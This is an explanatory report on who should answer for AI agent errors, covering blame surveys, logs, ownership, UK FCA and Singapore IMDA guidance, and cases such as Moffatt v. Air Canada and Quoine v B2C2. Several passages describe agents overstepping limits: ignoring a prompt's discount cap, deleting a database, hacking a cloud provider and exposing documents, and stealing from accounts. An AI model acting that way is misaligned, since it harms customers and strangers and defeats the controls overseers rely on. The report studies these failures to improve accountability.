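Figures attributed to ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure IT systems, are quite different. In that survey, 28% named the board or executives, 20% did not know, 18% named the chief information or technology officer, and only 2% named the vendor. The results can differ this much even if respondents share the same moral outlook, because the answers reported from Wharton describe people by their closeness to the task (the user, the user's manager), while ISACA's describe them by rank. Someone who thinks responsibility rises to the top of a company has an obvious answer in the ISACA survey but might have had to settle for "manager" or "risk team" in Wharton's.

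Entrepreneur describes the first group in the Wharton question as employees using the tool, whereas Báo Hà Tĩnh, also relying on Bloomberg, describes them as employees who deployed it. The difference may only be a matter of translation, but it is important because an employee who deploys an agent may have chosen its permissions, while one who merely uses it probably did not.

Tech.co's *Business Leaders Can’t Agree on Who’s to Blame for AI Mistakes* asked, much more narrowly, who is responsible if a manager lets an employee use a tool such as ChatGPT for an important task and the tool makes a consequential error. The possible answers covered the AI tool, the employee and the manager, but not the vendor or the risk team, and the wording reminded respondents that the manager had given permission. Almost 32% blamed the employee alone. With only 69 answers, the margin of error is about 11 percentage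 points either way, so the result is compatible with Wharton's quarter.

Other surveys ask respondents to predict who will be blamed rather than judge who should be. The software company Workato commissioned a survey of 1,001 senior IT decision-makers at large US organisations in May 2026. Three in four expected IT leadership to be held responsible if an agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer, according to Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026). That was more than twice the share who named the vendor. Almost a quarter thought they would lose their own job over a serious public incident.

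These executives may expect to become a moral crumple zone themselves. About six in ten said IT had not formally approved most of the agents in use at their organisation, and according to the survey, business units and employees deploy a third of agents without IT's supervision. But a chief information officer has far more power than the engineer at AWS, and could at least block some unapproved agents from company systems. Workato sells software for controlling agents, so it benefits if IT executives are worried.

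Respondents' own jobs probably influence their answers as well. When the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer surveyed 108 executives and board members about who should lead on AI, 90% of the board members named top executives and their direct reports. Fortune (2026) contrasts them with the executives, who were split four ways. But 32% of the executives named top management as a group and 22% named the level just below it, so about 54% gave roughly the same answer as the board members. In a survey of 801 top executives reported in Stagwell's *85% of the C-Suite Say Their AI Tech Stacks Are Disconnected* (2026), 42% of chief executives believed they owned the coordination of their company's AI tools, and 57% of technology leaders believed the same of themselves. Neither survey asked about blame for an error, which people may be less willing to accept than ownership of a strategy.

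Many respondents may not have had a settled view. Jeremy Korst, a leader of the Wharton study, said that when he asks senior executives who is responsible, they most often reply that they have never thought about it, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh. People who first consider a question while filling in a form are likely to be influenced by the answers it offers.

A leader who blames the user may be assuming a level of training that the user never had. In the same study, 78% of leaders believed that employees receive adequate AI training, but only 56% of entry-level and mid-level employees agreed, Business Wire reports. Some employees also don't know how to report a fault. In a 2025 survey by the software company Asana, a third of 2,025 office workers in the US and UK had no idea whom to contact about an AI problem, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*.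 If one of them had noticed the 85% discount in its first ten minutes, the price might well have stayed up while they looked for someone to report it to.

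## Dividing responsibility between the product team, IT and the developers

After the 85% discount, the electronics company could easily find the employee who had typed the prompt. It would have been harder to find out who had let the system publish prices without a minimum, which matters just as much in deciding who should answer for the loss. The company could find this out only if someone had started keeping records before anything went wrong.

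### Reconstructing the decision

No single team has all the information a company needs to reconstruct an agent's decision. The company needs to know what people told the agent to do, what access they gave it, how they set it up, what it did, and whether anyone tried to stop it.

| Record | What it should contain | Who keeps it | What the company can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The goal, the prompt and who wrote them | Product team | Whether the agent followed a bad instruction or ignored a good one |
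| Permission grant | What the agent may do, who asked for this, who granted it and when it ends | IT organisation | Whether anyone meant the agent to have this access |
| Version and configuration | Model version, built-in instructions, tools, approval settings | IT for the settings, the agent provider for the rest | Whether something changed shortly before the failure |
| Action log | Each command the agent sent, with its time and result | IT, and the makers of connected tools | What the agent did and which customers it affected |
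| Override attempts | Who tried to block, stop or reverse the action, and what happened | IT | Whether staff noticed too late, lacked authority or used a stop that failed |

The public accounts of the discount, the PocketOS deletion and the AWS outage don't describe the approval settings, so it is still unclear whether anyone approved those actions.

The log also has to show which agent acted. IMDA's framework recommends that each agent have its own identity and that the company record whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. At PocketOS, a log that identified commands only by their token would not have shown whether the agent or an ordinary script had sent them.

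The framework also recommends logs that nobody can delete. People sometimes rewrite incident summaries, as somebody at Amazon reportedly did before the meeting on the retail outages, so a company should store the original log where neither the agent nor its operators can edit it.

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, combines several of these records for an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the agent a digital authorisation that lists the employee records it may use, the limits on expense claims and the largest total it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those terms and records every step, including the blocked ones. If the agent overpaid somebody, the company could check whether the director had set the limits too high or the agent had made an error within them. Terminal 3 itself supplied this case study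 to IMDA, and it describes no incident that tested the system.

An agent's own explanation is weak evidence of the cause, so a better test is to run the same version of the agent with the same instruction many times in a copy of the shop. If it posts the 85% discount in 95 of 100 runs, the instruction is probably at fault, and a short test before launch would have caught the problem. If it does so only once in 100 runs, a test of 20 runs would have missed the error about 82% of the time, so it would be harsh to blame the product team for missing it.

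Rerunning the agent requires the old model, which the supplier may have replaced. Before buying, a company should find out how long the supplier keeps old versions and whether it will share its logs. IMDA's framework advises companies to look for another supplier, or give the agent a narrower job, if they can't get features such as a record of tool calls.

### Who should answer for the outcome

Companies can make the business owner of a process accountable for an agent, or the IT organisation, or the person running the agent, or several of them jointly.

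The business owner wanted the agent, benefits from it and can tell whether its decisions are good. A pricing manager, for example, can judge whether a 30% discount is too much. But making her responsible for the agent usually fails when she doesn't understand the technology. She may accept an agent without knowing that its account can do far more than change prices.

IT better understands what each agent can access, and it can apply the same rules to every agent and shut one down quickly. But IT doesn't know what the price should be, and the product team has little reason to be careful if it gets the profit while IT takes the blame. IT may respond by refusing almost every request. Other departments may then deploy agents without telling IT, as some already do, according to the Workato survey.

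The person running the agent is often the first to see a mistake and can correct the prompt at once. Sometimes, as with Alexey Grigorev, this person also controls the agent's access and approval settings, so it is reasonable for them to answer for everything. In a larger company, different people make these decisions, so the user takes the blame for permissions that somebody else granted. An agent that runs on a nightly schedule may not have a user.

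Joint accountability fits many incidents, because a poor instruction often does serious damage only when the agent also has overly broad access. It also prevents a team from dismissing a problem as somebody else's. But when it fails, it is usually because each team assumes another has checked. Joint owners may also disagree in an emergency, such as when somebody must decide within minutes whether to take a shop's prices offline.

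The business owner is usually the best choice because that person can weigh the agent's benefits against its errors. For an agent that repairs cloud systems, like Kiro, the business process is running those systems, so the owner should be an engineering or IT manager rather than somebody in marketing or sales.

PwC Singapore uses this model for a set of agents that draft sections of internal reports, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and for ensuring proper human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, an internal development team builds and monitors the system, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. This is an easier case than pricing because the agents only produce drafts.

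### Why the owner needs the power to suspend the agent

An owner who can explain an agent's mistakes but can't change or suspend it lacks the authority the job requires. Suppose the pricing manager asks for a minimum price in the shop system, and IT says it will take three months. If she can suspend the agent, she can decide whether to run it without a minimum until then, and the company can fairly ask her to defend that decision if it turns out badly. If she can't suspend it, she will have to answer for a risk she had no way to avoid while waiting for IT.

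An agent's owner also needs enough time to supervise it. Spending half an hour a week on each of 40 agents takes 20 hours, which is probably more than a manager with other work can spare. If a company lists the same executive as the owner of every agent, it can tell the board who is responsible, but the agents get hardly any supervision.

Having one accountable owner doesn't relieve anyone else of their duties. The pricing manager answers to the chief executive for the whole result. IT answers to the pricing manager for the access it granted, and the agent provider answers to the company for what it promised. If IT gave the agent more access than the pricing manager had requested, she still has to explain the loss and make sure customers get a remedy, but the company shouldn't blame her for IT's error.

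When one person is named as an agent's owner, other people may become less careful about it. Companies can reduce this risk by also naming a person for each duty. If the company records that a particular engineer must review the agent's permissions every quarter, that engineer can't reasonably assume the owner is doing it.

### What each party controls

The table below adapts a list by IMDA's working group of what each party controls, what it doesn't control and what errors it might make. IMDA treats the deployer as a single party, but the table separates the deployer's product team from its IT organisation. Most of the examples in the last column come from the cases in earlier sections.

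| Party | What it controls | What it does not control | A failure it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, stated limits on use | How others adapt the model, prompt it and use it | A model that often ignores clear instructions |
| Tool maker | How the tool works and what each token allows | When an agent calls the tool | A token that allows far more than its purpose requires |
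| Agent provider | Built-in instructions, choice of tools, approval and logging features | How the deployer uses the agent | An agent with no way to require approval |
| IT organisation | Permissions, connections to company systems, technical limits | Flaws inside a supplier's product | Permission to publish prices for an agent that only had to draft them |
| Product team | The goal, the choice of task, the limits it requests | Flaws inside a supplier's product | A pricing agent launched without a minimum price |
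| End user | The prompt, and monitoring or approval where the design allows | Access that somebody else granted | A wrong figure in a prompt |

It is fair to hold a party responsible for what it controls only if it also knows enough to use that control. A shop that relies on an instruction to the model to protect its prices doesn't know how often the model ignores instructions. The model developer may know this from tests, but not that the shop relies on that instruction. IMDA's paper therefore recommends allocating responsibility by access to information and closeness to end users as well as by control.

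*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a Microsoft-funded research project, points out that commercial confidentiality can keep the firm that uses the AI from learning about a risk. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The regulated firm using the AI would remain the main responsible party.

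These proposals suggest that in most companies, each party should answer for the failures it could have prevented, and the owner should answer for the decision to deploy. The owner would then be accountable, though not to blame, for failures that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

A rule that holds a party responsible for every failure it "could have prevented" is too broad. A chief executive could prevent every agent error by banning agents, and a model developer could do so by never releasing a model. The rule is fair only if it is limited to failures the party could have prevented with reasonable measures, given what it knew or should have found out.

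Members of the Singapore group disagreed about how much to expect of model developers. Some thought a developer should guard only against general risks, such as invented facts or leaked data, because it can't anticipate every use of its model. Others replied that developers have the most control over the model and should do more to protect everyone who builds on it or uses it. Under the rule, responsibility depends on the type of failure. The developer is responsible if the model ignores plain instructions in many different settings, but a shop that never sets a minimum price can't expect the developer to have chosen one.

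### When several parties share control

Sometimes either of two parties could have prevented the harm alone. If the product team forgot to ask for a minimum price, and IT connected the agent to the shop without noticing that it was missing, both should answer for the omission. The company must then decide whose job the check will be in future, and cost is a good guide. Suppose IT can add a minimum price for $2,000, while human review of 500 price changes a year costs $60,000, at the $120 per review assumed earlier. In that case, IT should build the limit and the product team should choose the figure.

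Responsibility is harder to divide when neither party knew enough to foresee the error. For example, a product team might write "sale price: 15%" in a prompt, and the agent always takes 15% off. One night the provider installs a newer model, and with the same prompt the agent now sets the price at 15% of the original, an 85% discount. The provider has never seen the prompt, and the product team doesn't know about the update. Reed and colleagues note that a risk can come from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, without any single party's decision creating it.

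The rule still works here if it includes a duty to share information. The provider could have announced the update, and the deployer could then have repeated its tests. IMDA's framework lists model updates among the changes that should trigger a review. The provider should answer for failing to give notice, and the deployer should answer if it ignored the notice. If both did their part and the tests still missed the problem, the only thing left to answer for is the owner's decision to deploy.

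A party could also try to escape responsibility by avoiding control. IT might decline to monitor agents so that nobody can accuse it of missing a warning, or a provider might leave out approval screens and say that approval was never its job. So the rule has to cover controls that a party could reasonably have been expected to build. Only Railway could have created the domain-only token that Crane wanted, so it should answer for the excessive permissions of the token PocketOS had. PocketOS should answer for leaving that token where an agent could read it, though it deserves less blame if it had not been told what the token could do.

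When records are missing, the company may be unable to tell which party could have prevented the failure. A sensible default is to hold whoever should have kept the record responsible. If IT can't show who asked for permission to publish prices, the company should treat IT as having granted that permission on its own initiative. This will sometimes be unfair, for example when a log fails through no fault of IT's, but the opposite default would reward a team for keeping poor records.

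### The discount under three possible causes

The table covers the mistaken prompt that Walter describes and two other possible causes of the same price. The details are invented, and the loss is the $350,000 assumed earlier.

| Cause | Who remedies the customer | Who fixes the fault | Whose budget bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad instruction: the employee typed 85% instead of 8.5% | The company, led by the product owner | The product team corrects the prompt and chooses a minimum price, and IT builds it into the shop | Product team |
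| Excessive access: the system should only have drafted the price but was able to publish it | The company, led by the product owner | IT removes the permission and looks for other agents that have it | IT if it granted more than the product team requested, otherwise the product team |
| Ignored limit: the prompt banned discounts above 30%, and the model posted 85% anyway | The company, led by the product owner | IT enforces the limit in the shop, and the agent provider investigates with the model developer | Product team, less anything the company recovers from the provider |

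In every row, the shop provides the customer's remedy. Customers dealt with the shop and can't tell which team or supplier made the error, so they shouldn't have to wait while those parties argue. What the law entitles them to is a separate question.

The product team, not the employee, pays for the bad instruction out of its budget. A single slip of the finger could cost $350,000 only because the product owner had launched the system without a minimum price. If IT had promised to build one and forgotten, the product team and IT should share the loss.

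It is fair to charge the product team for the loss even though the model disobeyed a clear limit, because the owner chose to rely on a sentence in a prompt when the shop system could have enforced the same figure. The result should be different if the provider had sold the limit as a technical control that the model couldn't get round. The owner's reliance on it would then have been reasonable, and the company should try to recover the loss from the provider.

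Which budget covers a $350,000 error affects what teams do next, even though the company loses the same amount either way. Suppose there is a 40% chance of one such error in a year, and a price floor costing $20,000 would prevent it. The floor would save the company an expected $140,000. But if a central fund pays for errors, the product team gains nothing by spending the $20,000.

Charging a small team for the whole loss could wipe out its budget and tempt it to hide mistakes. The company could charge the team only the first $75,000 of any loss. The team's expected loss would then be $30,000, which is still enough to make the floor worth buying.

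### Personal accountability in UK financial services

Most companies can divide accountability however they like, but financial firms in the UK have less choice. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) explains that the senior managers regime makes named individuals responsible for regulated activities and requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches of the rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is one of the regulators that enforce it. A bank whose agent decides on customers' loans has to take the regime into account, but a retailer doesn't come under it by selling headphones.

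The "reasonable steps" test depends on what the senior manager did to prevent a breach, so a breach alone doesn't show that the manager failed. Suppose a bank's agent wrongly refuses 3,000 refunds of account fees in a week. The manager would have a good defence if they had studied the test results before launch, received regular error figures and suspended the agent when complaints rose, but a poor one if they had signed the launch form and never asked about the agent again. This example is an illustration, not an official list of steps.

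In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the regulator expects senior managers to understand the AI risks in their own areas and to seek expert help where they need it. The FCA also found that some firms had deployed AI before deciding who would govern it. When risks emerged, their staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability.

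Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees each AI model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it. These can be different people. For example, an IT team can monitor a pricing agent while the pricing manager remains its owner. Using an outside supplier doesn't transfer the duty. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) summarises the regulator's position that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms, technology vendors or language models.

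It is less clear what counts as reasonable when an agent acts without approval. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) reports that the FCA published the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail financial services, on 6 July 2026, and that the review concluded the regulatory framework "remains sound". But Reed and colleagues quote a passage in which the review also describes a potential gap, where the regulator can't identify who was in fact responsible or the responsible people can't exercise "meaningful human control".

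Aveni's *Mills Review findings*, an article by a software vendor, says the review found that the regime works well while people operate the AI or collaborate with it, but that difficulties begin when people only approve or observe what it does. Firms that responded to the review didn't want new rules for AI, but CMS's *The Mills Review* says how "reasonable steps" applies remains an open question. The review recommended that the regulator clarify how the regime applies when decisions are spread across several systems, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026).

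David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the FCA's October examples did little to explain what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). In November, the FCA followed them with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for firms and technology providers. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA reminded firms that the business and its senior managers keep their obligations when it uses agents. This makes clear who is responsible, but managers also need to know how much testing and monitoring is enough.

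There are good reasons to leave the test flexible. A small advice firm with one scheduling agent shouldn't need the same controls as a bank with hundreds of agents moving money, and a fixed checklist would soon be out of date. But managers whose careers are at stake can't tell in advance whether their checks will satisfy the regulator, so they may ban useful agents or produce paperwork mainly to protect themselves. More worked examples would help, especially of agents that act alone. They could show, for instance, how many of an agent's decisions a firm sampled and what error rate led it to suspend the agent.

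### Singapore's framework compared

Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, published on 20 May 2026 and updated on 5 June, is almost the opposite of the UK regime. It is a guide to good practice with no penalties of its own, and it doesn't require a company to name a senior manager, but it gives much more detail about what people should do.

The framework suggests dividing the work among four groups. Senior leaders decide what the company may use agents for and what data the agents may access. Product teams set the requirements, then build, test and monitor the agent. Cybersecurity teams define the basic protections and attack the system to find weaknesses. Users follow company policy, attend training and report faults.

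IMDA's product teams include software engineers, so they do some of the work that other companies give to IT or an outside developer. This division is only an illustration in the framework, and a company that copies it still has to decide who grants and withdraws an agent's access. Control of access is probably the most important duty to add in a company with a separate IT organisation.

Several of the recommendations would help an owner show that they had supervised an agent properly. One is to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since very fast approvals and very few rejections may mean that nobody is really checking. Another is to refuse an action by default when the human supervisor can't be reached. The Singapore group's real case shows that the refusal has to come from a system the agent can't bypass.

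The framework is weaker on who is ultimately accountable. It says a company should tie each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. A supervising agent can't be accountable, so someone would have to trace the chain back to a person. A department has the same weakness as joint accountability, because everyone in it can assume that a colleague is watching the agent. A company using the framework should also tie each agent to one named person.

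The two approaches could work well together. A senior manager at a UK bank could use Singapore's recommendations to plan what to check, although following them wouldn't prove to the FCA that the manager had taken reasonable steps. A retailer in Singapore could borrow the UK idea of giving one senior person responsibility for a whole area, without the legal penalties.

### Blame-free reviews and personal accountability

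Many software companies hold blame-free reviews after an incident to find its causes. Staff describe what they did and what they knew at the time, and the company promises not to punish honest mistakes, because the causes are difficult to find if everyone is protecting themselves. Naming one person to answer for an agent can seem to conflict with this promise.

Suppose an on-call engineer saw the 85% discount at 2.10 pm but thought it was a promotion, and didn't stop the sales until 2.50 pm. If she expects punishment, she may say she first noticed the price at 2.45 pm. The company would then conclude that it needed a faster alert, when the real problem was that she couldn't tell a mistake from a promotion and didn't feel free to stop the agent while she found out.

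UK financial firms face both demands. The FCA expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems and wants firms' incident reporting to cover significant AI failures and near-misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. Near-misses are especially easy to hide, because no customer complains about a wrong price that somebody corrected before it went live.

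It is best to keep the two processes separate. The review establishes what happened and what to change. A different person then considers whether the owner did the job properly, mainly using records from before the incident, such as the test results, the permission grant and any warnings the owner received. The owner should attend the review and speak openly, like everyone else. The engineer's honest account of her 40-minute delay should not become evidence against her.

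The promise of no punishment shouldn't protect anyone who deletes a log, lies to the review or deliberately switches off an approval gate to save time. Staff also need to know beforehand that the company can't make promises on behalf of a court or a regulator, either of which may later obtain the review. Some will say less as a result, but they would probably say even less at the next review if they found this out only after speaking freely.

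Critics of blame-free reviews worry that they let senior people escape responsibility. Reviewers might call the missing price floor a "process failure" when an executive had refused to spend $20,000 on it. Deciding accountability separately from the review addresses this, provided the decision covers executives as well as the named owner. If the pricing manager asked for the floor in writing and the executive turned her down, the executive should answer for that refusal.

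A company's public statements also affect what its employees will tell reviewers. Even if Amazon was right to call the AWS outage "user error", an engineer there who makes a similar mistake next year may remember that description when deciding how much to admit.

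## Liability to customers and other outsiders

The way a company divides responsibility among its teams and suppliers doesn't bind its customers. A customer can bring a claim against the company no matter which team made the mistake, but must show a legal right to compensation or to the goods at the price the agent offered. Outsiders who never dealt with the company usually find this harder to show.

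### The Air Canada chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the airline issuing their ticket. In fact Air Canada didn't accept applications after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page that explained this. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but the airline refused to pay.

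In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled mostly in Moffatt's favour. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called the argument remarkable and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

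Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which means causing loss by carelessly giving someone wrong information. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The airline argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but did not explain why a customer should trust one page more than another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the reduced fares, including taxes and charges. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

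The tribunal awarded this as compensation for relying on a wrong answer, and didn't decide that the chatbot's answer was a contractual promise. The difference matters for the British shop owner whose chatbot reportedly agreed to an 80% discount. If he cancels the order and returns the money, the customer has lost a bargain but may not be out of pocket. To get the goods at that price, the customer would have to prove a binding contract.

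Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The ruling is also a weak precedent because, as Business Law Today notes, it isn't a court decision. The tribunal decided the case on written submissions, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada didn't explain how the chatbot worked or provide the contract terms it wanted to rely on. A company that produced its test results and terms might do better, but it would still struggle to persuade a court that its chatbot was a separate legal entity.

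### Cancelling a contract that software made

A company whose agent sells at the wrong price will often want to cancel the sale. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) considered a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2*, which involved conventional trading software.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded on it using software designed by B2C2's director, Mr Boonen. When the software couldn't get market data, it fell back on a price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of the cryptocurrency ether. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine stopped the exchange's own program from producing quotes, and the exchange's systems then placed automatic orders to buy ether for two other traders. Those traders bought it from B2C2 in 13 trades at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

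Quoine's contract with its users made completed trades irreversible. The company had written a clause allowing it to cancel trades at abnormal prices, but had not given users enough notice for the clause to become part of the contract, so it had to argue that the trades were invalid because of a mistake.

Under Singapore law, one party's mistake about a fundamental term, such as the price, can undo a contract if the other party knew about the mistake. If the other party only ought to have known, a court can give relief only if that party also behaved unconscionably, for example by sharp practice. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when the software made them, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

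Four of the five judges looked at what Boonen knew when he wrote the program, and at anything he learned before the trades. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set out to exploit this. He had not, and had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority also thought the buyers had been mistaken about how reliably the exchange would work, which was not a term of the trades.

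The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed the trades to be reversed. He described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", and asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2 had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". He thought B2C2 had no good reason to keep a windfall that it immediately recognised as an error, when returning it would harm nobody else.

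The majority's best reply is that the parties had chosen to trade through software and had not reserved a right to review the results. If a court can decide afterwards whether each bargain was reasonable, traders can't be sure that any automated deal is final. Mance answered that people don't accept the risk of an obvious malfunction just by using computers. He would also have protected an innocent third party who had bought the bitcoin in the meantime.

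### Why the programmer's knowledge is a poor test for AI agents

The majority's approach depends on the software being deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. Boonen had chosen the fallback price himself, so it made sense to ask why. A product team that tells an AI agent to "buy stock at good prices" hasn't chosen any particular purchase, and its members may have no view about mistakes other companies might make.

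It is also unclear who counts as an agent's programmer. The model developer trained the model without knowing about the sale, the agent provider wrote general instructions, and the product team set the goal. The employee who typed the prompt may know the market best but not understand how the agent works. A court could find that none of them had the relevant knowledge. IMDA's paper notes that this may let a company disclaim responsibility because its own agent behaved unexpectedly.

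Suppose a wholesaler lists laptops at $90 instead of $900. A retailer's agent writes in its log that the price is probably a typing error, and orders 400. No employee reads the log until the laptops arrive. Under the majority's test, the retailer could argue that no employee knew of the mistake before the contract was made, and that it had programmed the agent to find bargains, not errors. Under Mance's test, it would probably have to give up the laptops, because any reasonable buyer who saw the price and the log would recognise the error.

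Mance's test seems better for cases like this, but its result is less certain when the price is merely unusual. A 40% discount might be a mistake, a clearance sale or an attempt to attract new customers. IMDA's group worried that the outcome would depend on what a court considered commercially reasonable. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own", so the question remains open even in Singapore.

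### Electronic agents in US law

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law written in 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as any program that acts without a person reviewing each step, which covers a simple web shop as well as an AI agent. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract with each other, or with a person, even if nobody on the company's side knew about it or reviewed the terms. Dickinson Wright says that if an agent clicks "I agree" or places an order, that probably counts as the company's agreement.

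The law firm adds that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, not as an agent in the legal sense. An employer can sometimes escape a contract if the employee had no authority to make it and the other side should have realised this. A company that makes the same argument about software is really saying that its own tool went wrong.

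Under Section 10, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can avoid the error's effect if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must also notify the other party promptly, follow reasonable instructions about returning what they received, and not have benefited from what they received. A customer who types 11 instead of 1 could use this rule if the shop's agent took the order without a confirmation step, but not if the agent displayed "11 headphones, $1,100" and asked the customer to confirm.

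The rule may not help customers who use their own agents, because it covers errors the individual makes. If a customer correctly asks an AI assistant for one pair of headphones and the assistant orders 11, the customer hasn't made the error. Section 10 refers cases that its specific rules don't cover to other law, including the ordinary law of mistake.

### Whether the company had to honour the 85% discount

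Section 10's rule for individuals protects people who make an error while using someone else's system. The electronics company couldn't have relied on it, because its employee made the error while using the company's own system. Section 14 further weakens the company's position, since a sale can be binding even if no employee reviewed the order.

The company might still argue that no contract existed. Many online shops say in their terms that an order is only an offer from the customer, which the shop accepts when it confirms the order or dispatches the goods. If this company's terms included this and it hadn't yet accepted the orders, it could refuse them. An automatic email saying "we have accepted your order" could defeat this argument.

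If there were contracts, the case for mistake would be stronger than Quoine's. The mistake concerned the price itself, and the buyers were presumably people, so a court could ask what they knew instead of what a programmer knew. In an earlier Singapore case, *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), buyers had ordered over 1,600 laser printers at S$66 each instead of S$3,854. The court refused to enforce the sales because the buyers knew the price was a mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal explained in *Quoine* that a buyer who deliberately ignores the obvious counts as knowing, and that a seller's carelessness doesn't automatically prevent relief.

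An 85% discount is less extreme than that one, which was about 98%, so the result could differ from buyer to buyer. A buyer who ordered one device after seeing a sale banner could plausibly have thought the price was a promotion, but one who ordered 30 for resale and told friends to hurry before the shop noticed would have much more trouble claiming that. If 100 of the 700 orders came from buyers like the second, cancelling them would save $50,000 at the $500 loss per order assumed earlier. The company would still lose $300,000 on the other 600, unless it had another reason to cancel them.

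The British shop owner has a similar argument. English law lets a seller out of a contract if the buyer must have realised that the offer didn't express the seller's real intention. A customer who spends an hour persuading a chatbot to raise a discount from 25% to 80% may well have realised this. But the owner would need evidence of what the customer knew, and his own statement that he never authorised the discount doesn't provide it.

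### Negligence when an agent harms a stranger

Contract law is of little use to people who have no contract with the company. In IMDA's hypothetical, Alice's personal-assistant agent hacks into a cloud provider, Z, while trying to book her a class. Z suffers downtime and loses money, and identity thieves use documents the agent exposed to steal from some of the people whose data they contain. Z and these people have no contract with Company Y, which supplied the agent to Alice, but they want compensation from Y and the others behind the agent.

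They would have to prove negligence, which first requires a duty of care. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty because it was selling him a service, but Y had no such relationship with Z. In Singapore, the claimant must show that the harm was foreseeable and that the two parties were close enough for a duty to be fair. If Y owes a duty to everyone whose computers its agent could reach, it owes one to almost the whole world. Some of the working group replied that suppliers who release agents for use at scale and control how those agents work should have potential victims in mind.

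Next, the claimants must show that somebody fell below a reasonable standard of care. This depends mainly on what each party controlled, as in the earlier table. Y might have failed to test whether its agent followed instructions or broke the law to finish a task. The maker of the browser tool has a better defence, because the tool only carried out the clicks the agent selected. But if the agent broke in through a website already known to be harmful, the tool maker might reasonably have blocked that site.

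Alice told her agent to ask before doing anything sensitive. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user", who could hardly have been expected to watch the agent all night when its main attraction is that it works while she sleeps. A court can also reduce Z's compensation if Z's poor security contributed to the loss. Z took industry-standard precautions in the hypothetical, but it is not settled whether a service that agents use should also take precautions designed for agents.

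The claimants must then prove that the failure caused their loss. If Y skipped a test, they must show that the test would probably have revealed the danger and led Y to fix it. They may need Y's code, the model developer's training records and an expert to interpret them. Some members of the group thought courts could handle this as they do other technical disputes, while others thought a claimant could find it nearly impossible to trace an error in a trained model.

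Even when the other elements of negligence are clear, courts in England and many US states are reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial loss. If the deletion of PocketOS's database left a rental firm without a customer's booking, and the customer missed an important meeting as a result, they might have no negligence claim against the coding agent's supplier, however careless the supplier had been.

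### Foreseeing the harm and foreseeing how it happens

A defendant in a negligence case is generally liable only for types of harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. It doesn't matter if the harm came about in an unexpected way. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the British case behind this rule, workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but burns were an obvious danger of paraffin lamps, so the boy won.

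Under this rule, many claims that an agent's behaviour was unforeseeable fail. IMDA's paper gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may never have imagined theft, but it should have known that a trading agent can lose people money. If the relevant type of harm is financial loss, failing to foresee the theft doesn't protect the company.

The answer changes if a court describes the harm more narrowly. Y could foresee that a personal assistant might cause financial loss by booking the wrong flight. It is less clear that Y could foresee strangers losing money to identity thieves after a break-in. "Financial loss" is too broad because almost any agent could cause it, and "identity theft after a hack at midnight" is too narrow because it includes details of how the harm happened. A sensible description would be somewhere in between, such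 as the exposure of other people's data. Y could foresee that more easily with an agent that can browse freely and handle private documents than with one that can only book classes.

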